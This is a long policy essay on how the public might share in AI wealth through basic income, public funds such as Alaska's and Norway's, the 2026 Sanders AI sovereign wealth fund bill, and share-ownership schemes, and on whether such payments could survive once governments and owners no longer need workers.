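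Meade's silent shares avoid this danger. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to vote, partly so that it can press companies to reduce discrimination by AI systems, which a silent shareholder can't do. They also warn that the public would lose most of this influence if shares went directly to individuals, since small shareholders rarely vote. Exley admits that even full public ownership could end up like a company town, where a few political insiders control the machines.

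### Whether people should be able to sell

If everyone received a $300,000 stake that they could sell, some would sell it to pay for a house, an operation or a bad business idea. If 3% of the remaining stakes were sold each year, nearly half would have been sold after twenty years, mostly to people who were already rich. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings, because the holdings would otherwise stop reducing inequality.

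The opposite view is that people should get cash and decide for themselves how to use it. Trammell and Ho note that anyone who wanted capital could buy shares with a UBI, but they give three reasons why a government might still provide capital directly. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership may give the rich dangerous political power, which harms everyone, not only those who sold their shares. One large fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, especially in companies that don't sell shares to the public.

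A ban on sales would also have to cover loans. Otherwise a lender could give somebody $200,000 today in return for all their future dividends, which amounts to a sale. If parents could leave their stakes to their children, an only child might inherit two while a child in a large family inherited a fraction of one, and the government would still need $300,000 for every newborn. Roemer's rule that holdings return to the state at death would provide most of that money. But a stake that its holder can't sell, borrow against or leave to anyone is hardly different from a social dividend, except that the holder may also get a vote.

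## What public funds have achieved and what is now proposed

Alaska has paid every resident a social dividend since 1982. Norway has a much larger public fund but uses the money for its state budget. Sweden had funds that bought company shares on behalf of workers, but abolished them within a decade.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay where companies found a huge oil field in 1968. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income would go into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 Senate bill that uses Alaska as a model. That is about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people.

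Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim the dividend, and children receive the same amount as adults. The dividend paid $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's text of the bill. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then as it did in 2025.

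By law, the dividend should be roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years. The state followed that formula until oil prices collapsed. Alaska had no state income tax or general sales tax to replace the lost revenue, so in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money to reduce the deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Since 2018, the legislature has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value each year for both dividends and public services, and it argues every year over how to divide the money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the old formula would have paid.

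The dividend doesn't seem to have reduced employment. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched it before 1982. They found no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less but recipients' spending created jobs for others. Like the Kenyan payments, Alaska's dividend comes mostly from outside the local economy, so a dividend funded by taxing local firms might not have the same effect.

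The payment has also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, or 2% to 3% of the population. But nobody can live on $1,000 a year, so Alaska provides little evidence about how a society would work if most people depended on a dividend.

### Norway's fund

The Norwegian state puts its petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which received its first deposit in 1996. By the end of 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner, around $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each Norwegian. More than half of this came from investment returns.

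Under a rule adopted in 2001, Norway's government can spend the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year, though it can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. This money covers about a quarter of the state budget. Divided equally, 3% of the fund would pay each person nearly $11,000 a year, but Norway uses it for pensions, health care and other services, and to keep taxes lower.

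Norway's fund and Alaska's would help with different problems if wages disappeared. A fund like Norway's could replace some of the lost tax revenue and keep hospitals open, but people would still need money for food. A fund that paid only cash would leave hospitals without revenue. Every year, Alaskans argue about how to divide one fund between cash payments and public services.

The fund invests only outside Norway, in thousands of companies. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and can't hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. It still lost 14% on its investments in 2022 and 23% in 2008. The spending rule protected the budget in both years because it ties spending to the fund's expected return, so the government doesn't have to cut spending whenever markets fall.

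### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In the 1950s and 1960s, Swedish unions negotiated similar pay for similar work throughout the economy. The most profitable firms could have paid more, so wage restraint increased their owners' profits. In response, Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main union confederation, proposed in 1975 that larger firms issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that the unions would run.

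This would have gradually given the funds control of firms. If a firm's yearly profit was 10% of its value, the funds would receive new shares worth 2% of the firm each year and own half of it after 35 years. If profit was 20% of its value, they would own half after 18 years.

The Social Democrats passed a much weaker law in 1983. Five regional funds bought ordinary shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small charge on payrolls. Each could hold at most 8% of the votes in a listed company. New money stopped in 1990, and the funds never owned more than a small part of the market.

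Opponents still rejected the weaker law. About 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983, and employers saw it as a first step towards Meidner's original plan. The funds also had few committed defenders. They paid their required return into the pension system, so no worker received a dividend, and even the Social Democratic finance minister disliked them. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, abolished the funds and gave much of the money to research foundations.

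The Swedish funds show how much resistance a government can meet when it takes shares from existing owners, even in a country with strong unions. They were too small and short-lived to test whether shared ownership ruins firms.

### Starting with private assets

Alaska and Norway avoided that resistance because they owned the oil before any company extracted it. They only had to decide what to do with their own income. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, uses this difference to argue that neither fund is a precedent for taking shares in AI companies, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

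Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who introduced the 2026 bill, replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on books, songs, computer code and conversations that millions of people created. This is a reasonable case for paying the public something. But an AI company's value also comes from its researchers, chips and investors' money, and the argument doesn't show how much comes from each. Alaska's oil would have belonged to the state even if nobody had drilled for it. Setting the public's share of an AI company at half is a political choice, and investors would see it as a loss, unlike the oil companies that signed leases for oil Alaska already owned.

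### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would have to issue enough new shares for a public fund to own half the company, which would halve the value of every existing share.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. This would prevent a parent company from moving profits out of a subsidiary that the public partly owns, a problem Bearer-Friend and Polcz described. A company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over 60% instead of 50%. Companies usually could not escape the tax by moving their headquarters abroad.

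A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even when this reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Under Meade's proposal, by contrast, the state would have no say in managing the companies whose shares it held.

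The Senate text also applies the tax to shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $1,000, half of it already publicly owned, and it sells $100 of new shares to pay for a data centre worth $100. It must also give the fund an equal number of new shares for free. The company is now worth $1,100, but the new shares account for $200 of that. The old shares are therefore worth $900, and the original private owners' half has fallen from $500 to $450. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $200.

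Companies would therefore avoid selling shares and rely on loans and their own profits, which are the hardest funding for a young company to get. Sanders could fix this by having the fund pay for its half of any new shares a company sells for cash.

### What each fund could pay

At June's share prices, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill allows it to pay out 5% of its value a year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 a person. At the more cautious 4% used earlier for a $12,000 payment, it would pay

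$7 trillion × 0.04 ÷ 340 million ≈ $820

The table compares this with other funds at the same rate. Altman has suggested that every leading American AI company give up 5% of its shares. The second row shows what that would raise from all the companies in the Sanders bill, probably a wider group.

| Fund | Value | People sharing it | Yearly payment per person at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | 340 million | $5 |
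| 5% of all companies in the Sanders bill | $700 billion | 340 million | $82 |
| 50% of all companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | 340 million | $820 |
| Alaska's fund | $89 billion | 740,000 | $4,800 |
| Norway's fund | About $2 trillion | 5.6 million | $14,000 |

Norway's fund is smaller than the Sanders fund would be, but it could pay each person about seventeen times as much because far fewer people share it. The Sanders fund would have to be nearly fifteen times larger to pay each person $12,000. The companies might become that valuable if they replaced most of the workforce, but they would also have to keep that value despite competition.

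The bill lets Congress use the money for direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would decide how much went to each, as Alaska's legislature does, so the bill doesn't guarantee that anyone would receive even $820.

### Other proposals and their status

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund, though it calls its ideas "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Altman had earlier suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value a year, payable in shares. If companies issued no other shares, the public would own about 22% of them after ten years and half after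 about 27.

A more specific offer would give the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. Altman would put the shares in a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The talks were still very preliminary when they became public in July.

Dario Amodei has shown some openness to public stakes but has also written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a UBI, according to Quartz (2026). A tax would fund the same payment without anyone having to value or manage shares. Paying $820 a person would take $280 billion, about 0.9% of American GDP.

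President Trump has also supported a public stake. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already bought into Intel and IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, though DeHaven points out that an executive order can't create one.

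So far, Americans have received more from Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028 (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). If that deposit grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18, and a yearly withdrawal of 4% would be about $96.

In November, Elon Musk and his company SpaceX promised shares for these accounts too. The total value reported in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) comes to about $250 for each of the country's roughly 73 million children. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, so its other shareholders bear part of the cost, and Musk can't hand over his half until June 2027, according to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026). *Innovation Accounts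 should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) presents a separate proposal to give adults accounts that hold technology shares, so that they can share in wealth from AI.

In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has argued for a national fund that would help give every citizen some capital. The government's existing National Wealth Fund finances infrastructure and industrial projects but pays citizens nothing.

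None of the American plans for a broad public fund is close to becoming law. The Sanders bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although Sanders can reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may improve its chances of a hearing, but Trump could still veto it.

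### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven's main objection is that the government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. It also buys from them, investigates them and sometimes takes them to court. OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that accepting the offer would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit such releases.

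A tax on profits creates a similar interest, but a shareholding makes the cost of regulation easier to see. A share price reflects all the future profits investors expect, so it can fall on the day a government announces a rule. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 1%, the Sanders fund would immediately lose $70 billion, which politicians would find harder to ignore than the resulting drop of about $8 a person in its yearly payment.

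The bill tries to limit this problem. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving, and the commission would have to publish its votes. These rules would prevent commissioners from enriching themselves, but the government would still have an interest in a high share price. Norway's fund largely avoids the conflict by investing abroad, in companies Norway doesn't regulate. But Norway also owns 67% of Equinor, which it does regulate, so a state can tolerate the conflict if its regulators are independent enough.

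Critics also expect companies to benefit from having the government as a partner. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a strong incentive never to let them fail. The bill bans the fund from rescuing insolvent companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if a collapse would also cut everyone's dividend. A company might offer shares in the hope of lighter rules. Giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI would leave its other shareholders better off if friendlier treatment raised the company's value by more than about 5.3%.

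The fund would also gain from weaker competition, since it would own half of every large AI company. In the earlier example, a monopoly created $25 of rent but cost buyers $37.50. The fund would receive $12.50 of that rent, far less than the public would lose as customers. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, which seems essential. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and hurt consumers anyway.

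### Companies that pay no dividends

A shareholder receives cash only from dividends or from selling shares. Private owners would receive the same dividends on their half of the shares, so for the fund to collect $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. That is about a sixth of the pre-tax profits of all American corporations.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how far an AI company can be from paying a dividend. It had revenue of $17 billion but an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, though most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can turn into shares. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mainly on computing. The company would have to pay any dividend with borrowed money or money from new investors, and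 under the Sanders bill, it would have to give the fund another free share for every share it sold to those investors.

A stake in Anthropic could still have value despite the loss, because investors value fast-growing companies for the profits they expect later, and a fund can sell shares in the meantime. The bill neither requires nor clearly forbids sales. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. If the companies' value grew by 10% a year, the fund's value would still grow by 4.5% a year after the sales. Selling shares is therefore a workable way to pay people while AI companies grow quickly, but the public gives up some control each year.

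### Putting all the money into AI

AI shares fell sharply in late 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). If the Sanders fund had fallen as much as that index, it would have lost $1.75 trillion in two months, and the payment at 4% would have dropped from about $820 to $620.

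The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders claims that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. This is true only in the sense that a shareholder doesn't have to pay a company's debts. The fund would own half the shares, so it would bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

The bill bases each year's payment on the fund's average month-end value during that fiscal year. Averaging over one year would have done little to protect the payment, because the fiscal year starts in October and the fall came in its first two months. Assuming prices then stayed level, the year's payment would have been 24% lower. A five-year average, which is closer to Alaska's rule, would have limited the first-year drop to about 5%.

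A fund that held the whole market would be safer than one that held only AI companies. Suppose two funds start with $7 trillion each. One holds only AI companies, and the other holds 25% AI companies and 75% other firms. The table gives the yearly payment per person at 4% in three hypothetical cases.

| | AI fund | Whole-market fund |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $820 | $820 |
| AI shares triple and others stay the same | $2,470 | $1,240 |
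| AI shares halve and others stay the same | $410 | $720 |
| AI shares stay the same and others rise by 60% | $820 | $1,190 |

The first case is the best argument for an AI fund, because if AI companies got rich by replacing workers, the payment would rise when people lost their wages. In the last case, AI also replaces workers, but competition keeps it cheap and the profits go to the banks, shops and factories that use it. The fund would then fail to pay out when people needed the money. The bill reduces this risk by including chip makers, data centres and robot companies, but it leaves out firms that only use AI.

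OpenAI's plan to invest in firms that use AI as well as those that make it is better in this respect. A fund for replacing wages should track capital income as a whole, because nobody knows which companies will receive it. But $7 trillion invested across the whole market would buy a much smaller part of each AI company, so the public would have less influence over them. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a diversified fund would not give it that power. Regulation could give the public that power without making people's income depend on one industry.

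### What people tell pollsters

Americans' answers about basic income depend on what pollsters ask. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% supported a UBI as a way to help Americans who lost their jobs because of AI. In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 45% favoured and 54% opposed a federal payment of about $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, whether or not they worked. Unlike the first question, the second gave an amount and drew attention to people who don't work, but it gave no reason for the payment. Neither question mentioned a tax or asked about owning shares, so the polls are weak evidence about support for a public fund.

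Pollsters have offered Alaskans a more realistic choice between ending the dividend and paying a state income tax. In 1984, about seven in ten chose to end the dividend. In 2017, after 35 years of payments, nearly two-thirds chose the tax.

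## Who could stop the payments

A governor of Alaska halved the state's dividend with a single veto, even though the dividend was popular. Any government that can afford a UBI can also decide to stop paying it, and how likely it is to do so depends partly on what the recipients could do about it.

### The bargaining argument

If all sixty workers in the small economy stay at home for a month, the owners lose about $33 of profit and the government loses about $17 of tax, so both have a reason to listen to the workers, even in a country without elections. Once machines do all the work, a strike costs nobody anything. A boycott would give people little more leverage, because those who live on a UBI can refuse to shop only until they get hungry, and cutting off their payments would reduce firms' sales just as a boycott would.

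In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this situation with the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government funded by oil needs wells, pipelines and guards, but has less need of healthy, educated people with salaries to tax. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same incentives, and to stop spending on ordinary people because it would bring no return.

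*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds that states rely on citizens for security and for running the legal system, as well as for tax. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated forces might not refuse such an order. The paper argues that AI could make states both less dependent on people and more capable.

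If this is right, a UBI could disappear even if it were affordable. But losing the power to strike is not enough to show this, because people who don't work may still have votes, and owners may have their own reasons to keep paying.

### Votes without work

Pensioners can't strike, and most pay less tax than they did when they worked, but rich countries still spend a large part of their budgets on them. Trammell and Ho cite the elderly, the disabled and the destitute as evidence that transfers to people whose labour has little market value can last.

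American pensioners won much of this by organising. In the 1930s Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, campaigned for a payment of $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within thirty days. Congress never adopted the plan, but *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters might react to AI, lists Townsend's movement among the pressures that produced the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic reforms. Older Americans still vote at high rates. About three-quarters of those over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

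Poor families with children have done much worse. In 1996, Congress replaced their federal cash assistance with a fixed yearly grant to the states. For every 100 families in poverty, the number receiving cash fell from 68 that year to 21 in 2020. Congress has kept the main grant at about $16.5 billion a year, so inflation has removed nearly half its value.

A UBI seems harder to cut than a guaranteed minimum income, because every voter would receive it. Under full automation, most voters would also depend on it. While most people still had jobs, few would receive a guaranteed minimum income, and a programme for a small, unpopular group has few defenders.

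The comparison with pensioners is imperfect, though. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, but the owner of a robot factory doesn't expect to need a UBI. Pensioners also vote in countries where the government still needs workers, so their success doesn't show whether elections would survive if the government stopped needing them.

### What oil states can and cannot show

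Oil states provide some evidence about this, because their governments can collect revenue without taxing their citizens much. In a 2001 study, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were more authoritarian, after accounting for other differences. Ross suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

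Other researchers doubt that oil was the cause. Countries with oil may have been authoritarian for older reasons, and weak governments may depend on oil because they never developed other industries. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the 19th century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. In some tests, resources were associated with more democracy.

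Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil wealth seemed to hinder transitions to democracy only after governments in many countries nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that researchers have mistaken the particular history of the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern.

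These studies don't show that easy revenue inevitably leads to autocracy. They give more reason to worry about countries where democracy is already weak, because the main effect in dispute is that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil. Botswana found diamonds soon after independence and has held elections ever since, and its ruling party gave up power peacefully in 2024 after losing for the first time. Carnegie Endowment (2017) treats the quality of a country's institutions as central to avoiding the resource curse.

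But democracy doesn't guarantee a dividend. Botswana spends its diamond revenue on schools, roads and health care, and remains very unequal. In Australia, mine owners stopped a resource tax. In 2010, the government proposed a 40% tax on mining profits above a normal return, with the state sharing the losses, much like the cash-flow tax described earlier. Mining companies spent about A$22 million campaigning against it. The prime minister lost office within two months, though partly for other reasons. The next government introduced a weaker tax, which parliament repealed in 2014.

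Autocracies do not always leave their people poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that provide their citizens with extensive public services. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people, is wrong to list them among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Iran came close to a UBI in 2010, when it began to pay nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month in place of cheap fuel and bread. But it left the amount unchanged for years while prices rose several times over.

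The comparison between AI and oil is also imperfect, because oil in the ground keeps much of its value if a government does nothing, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition wipes out AI rents, no government can rely on them for revenue. But a state could still fund itself by taxing land, power stations and data centres, and the bargaining argument requires only that the revenue doesn't come from people's work.

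### Whether owners would pay for peace

Owners might support a UBI because they fear what would happen without one. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), heads of AI companies see basic income as a source of political stability as well as demand. Some owners also need the recipients as customers, as Saint-Paul's luxury makers do.

Suppose the owners have $10,000 of capital and, without a UBI, would face a 5% chance each year of losing all of it in an uprising. If a UBI that costs them $300 a year cuts that chance to 1%, it saves them an average of $400 a year and is worth paying for. Then suppose automated security lowers the risk to 2% without a UBI. Cutting it to 1% with the same $300 would save them an average of only $100 a year, so they would stop paying.

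Saudi Arabia's response to the threat posed by the Arab uprisings of 2011 fits this reasoning. Within weeks, its king promised around $130 billion for housing, public jobs and benefits, but the money gave citizens no new power over the government. A government that pays to prevent unrest also needs to pay only enough to keep people quiet. The economist Noreena Hertz doubts that even a generous payment would keep them quiet forever, and warns that a stipend can be "tinder for revolt" if people have material comfort but no political power.

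The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a related explanation for why European elites extended the vote in the 19th century. A frightened elite can promise to share its income, but it can break the promise once the crowds go home. The vote made the promise more believable because people could use it to defend their share after the danger had passed. By this reasoning, workers should try to turn their current power into lasting rights while employers and governments still need them.

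Voters may have a good deal of power during the transition. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a serious backlash if American unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. In past elections, the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. The essay describes the two-point threshold as a guess and notes that the voting estimates come from ordinary recessions, when the economy was also shrinking. But people also change their votes when neighbours or relatives lose jobs, so the backlash could extend far beyond the unemployed. AI companies still need land, electricity and permits, and angry voters can elect governments that refuse to provide these.

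The essay therefore argues that social contracts drafted by AI companies will probably achieve little. It compares them to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not yet begun, and recommends that companies instead publish data on displacement so that people can bargain with better information. But if displacement happens quickly, waiting for clear data could use up much of the time when workers still have bargaining power.

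### Milanovic's surplus population

Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, describes a possible division between the owners of AI companies and a "surplus population" that has lost its work to AI and can't find new jobs. Most households already have little protection against ending up in the second group. According to Milanovic's *How to prevent an increase in income inequality due to new technologies*, about half of households receive no capital income in Norway, South Korea and China, where such income is most widely spread. The share is almost 60% in the United States and above 70% in other advanced countries.

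Milanovic, an economist who studies global inequality, sees three possible responses:

- Pay the surplus population a guaranteed minimum income. This might solve the economic problem but leave psychological and social ones.
- Give every citizen shares in the leading AI companies that they can't resell.
- Nationalise the companies and distribute their profits through a public fund.

The last two could give people the same income, but only nationalisation would put the companies under outside control. Milanovic thinks the case for nationalisation gets stronger the more dangerous AI appears, because companies racing one another have little time or interest in considering catastrophic risks. His argument is about safety, though, and the form of ownership that gives the state most control over AI may not best protect people's payments.

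### How each payment could end

Some AI leaders now favour giving people ownership rather than cash alone. According to Knight, Altman said in May that fixed payments would not be enough by themselves and that people should hold a stake in what AI produces. The table compares a UBI with three forms of ownership.

| Form of payment | Who can end it, and how | How it can shrink without being abolished |
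|---|---|---|
| UBI in the annual budget | The legislature, by leaving it out of a budget, or sometimes an executive with a veto | Prices rise and the payment doesn't |
| Public fund in the constitution | Whoever can amend the constitution | Politicians spend the earnings on something else |
| Individual shares that people can sell | The holder, by selling, or the state, by seizing them | The state taxes dividends, or companies stop paying them |
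| Individual shares that people cannot sell | The state, by seizing the shares or cancelling the scheme | The same, or the state lifts the ban and people sell |

An annual payment is the easiest to stop, even if people feel they have earned it. Ephram Nestor paid American Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having once been a Communist, and then stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension, ruling that contributors have no property right to their benefits and that Congress can change them. Social Security has survived because cutting it is unpopular, and a UBI would depend on the same protection.

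A constitution offers more security, but only for what its text covers. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Permanent Fund but not the dividend. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters, while a governor can cut the dividend unless three-quarters of legislators vote to override. A clause that guaranteed the payment itself would be harder to evade, but it would also make it harder to move money to hospitals in an emergency.

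Individual shares have stronger legal protection in most democracies. The American constitution, for instance, requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property. But the owners may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began to issue almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell the vouchers at once, and many sold them cheaply because they needed money or didn't know what they were worth. Company managers and wealthy investors ended up with much of the property.

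A ban on sales can prevent this. When Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971, it created corporations that generally issued 100 shares to each member, and it barred members from selling them for twenty years. A law signed in 1988 extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Because shareholders decide as a group, one person's urgent need for cash doesn't weaken everyone else's position. But the plan left out people born after 1971 unless they inherited shares or the corporation voted to include them.

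Governments can still take assets that people are barred from selling. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion, which workers had been required to build up, and promised them state pensions instead. This replaced property that the workers individually owned, at least on paper, with a government transfer.

### Power over the fund and power over the courts

A public fund also creates a danger that a UBI paid from taxes on private owners does not. If a government owns half of every large AI company, whoever wins an election controls the companies and the money that everyone lives on. A president could threaten to withhold the dividend from regions that voted for the opposition, and would not need taxes from workers or private owners. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to hinder democracy after governments took over the industry, public ownership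 is the form of ownership most like the oil states that worry Drago and Laine.

Under private ownership, the owners who pay for a UBI can campaign against the tax, as the Australian mining companies did, or move their investments abroad. Spreading shares among citizens limits the power of both politicians and large owners, but citizens still need a state because courts have to enforce their claims as shareholders. If citizens no longer have any influence over the courts, their shares may be no safer than a UBI. A fund that invests abroad, like Norway's, avoids control over companies at home but depends on foreign courts and governments. Those governments can freeze its assets, as Western countries did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

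Rich people may also make one another pay the tax. Trammell and Ho note that when one rich citizen cheats on tax today, the others in effect organise against the cheat, because their own taxes fund the legal system that forces the cheat to pay. They keep paying because they would be punished for stopping too. The same arrangement could sustain a UBI. But Trammell and Ho admit that the UBI would then rely on a carefully constructed game among the wealthy, and that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee. Share ownership helps if many people own shares and the law treats their shares exactly like those of the rich, because taking one group's property would then threaten everyone's.

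### Income and agency

A payment could last for centuries and still leave its recipients with no say over how society is run. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* makes this criticism of both UBI and public stakes in AI, since both are mainly ways to protect people's income.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) therefore assesses people's agency separately from their welfare. The two economists, who work at Google DeepMind, compare eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. They also consider how feasible each policy is and whether it would still work if AI affected jobs more or less than expected. Separate scores are useful because a UBI can lift someone out of poverty in a month without giving them any control over a company, while a public fund might take decades to pay much but give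 people votes from the start.

A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour. It recommends phasing in policies centred on a negative income tax, with targeted support for industry. Its method is automated and multi-agent, so the results are structured judgements about policies that no country has tried under such conditions.

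A negative income tax is a sensible choice for the transition because its payments rise automatically as people lose wages. But while most people still work, only some receive a payment and the rest get a tax bill. That makes it more like the cash assistance Congress cut in 1996 than like Social Security. A government could reduce the risk of cuts by sending everyone the full payment and collecting the tax separately, so that every voter would notice if the payment stopped.
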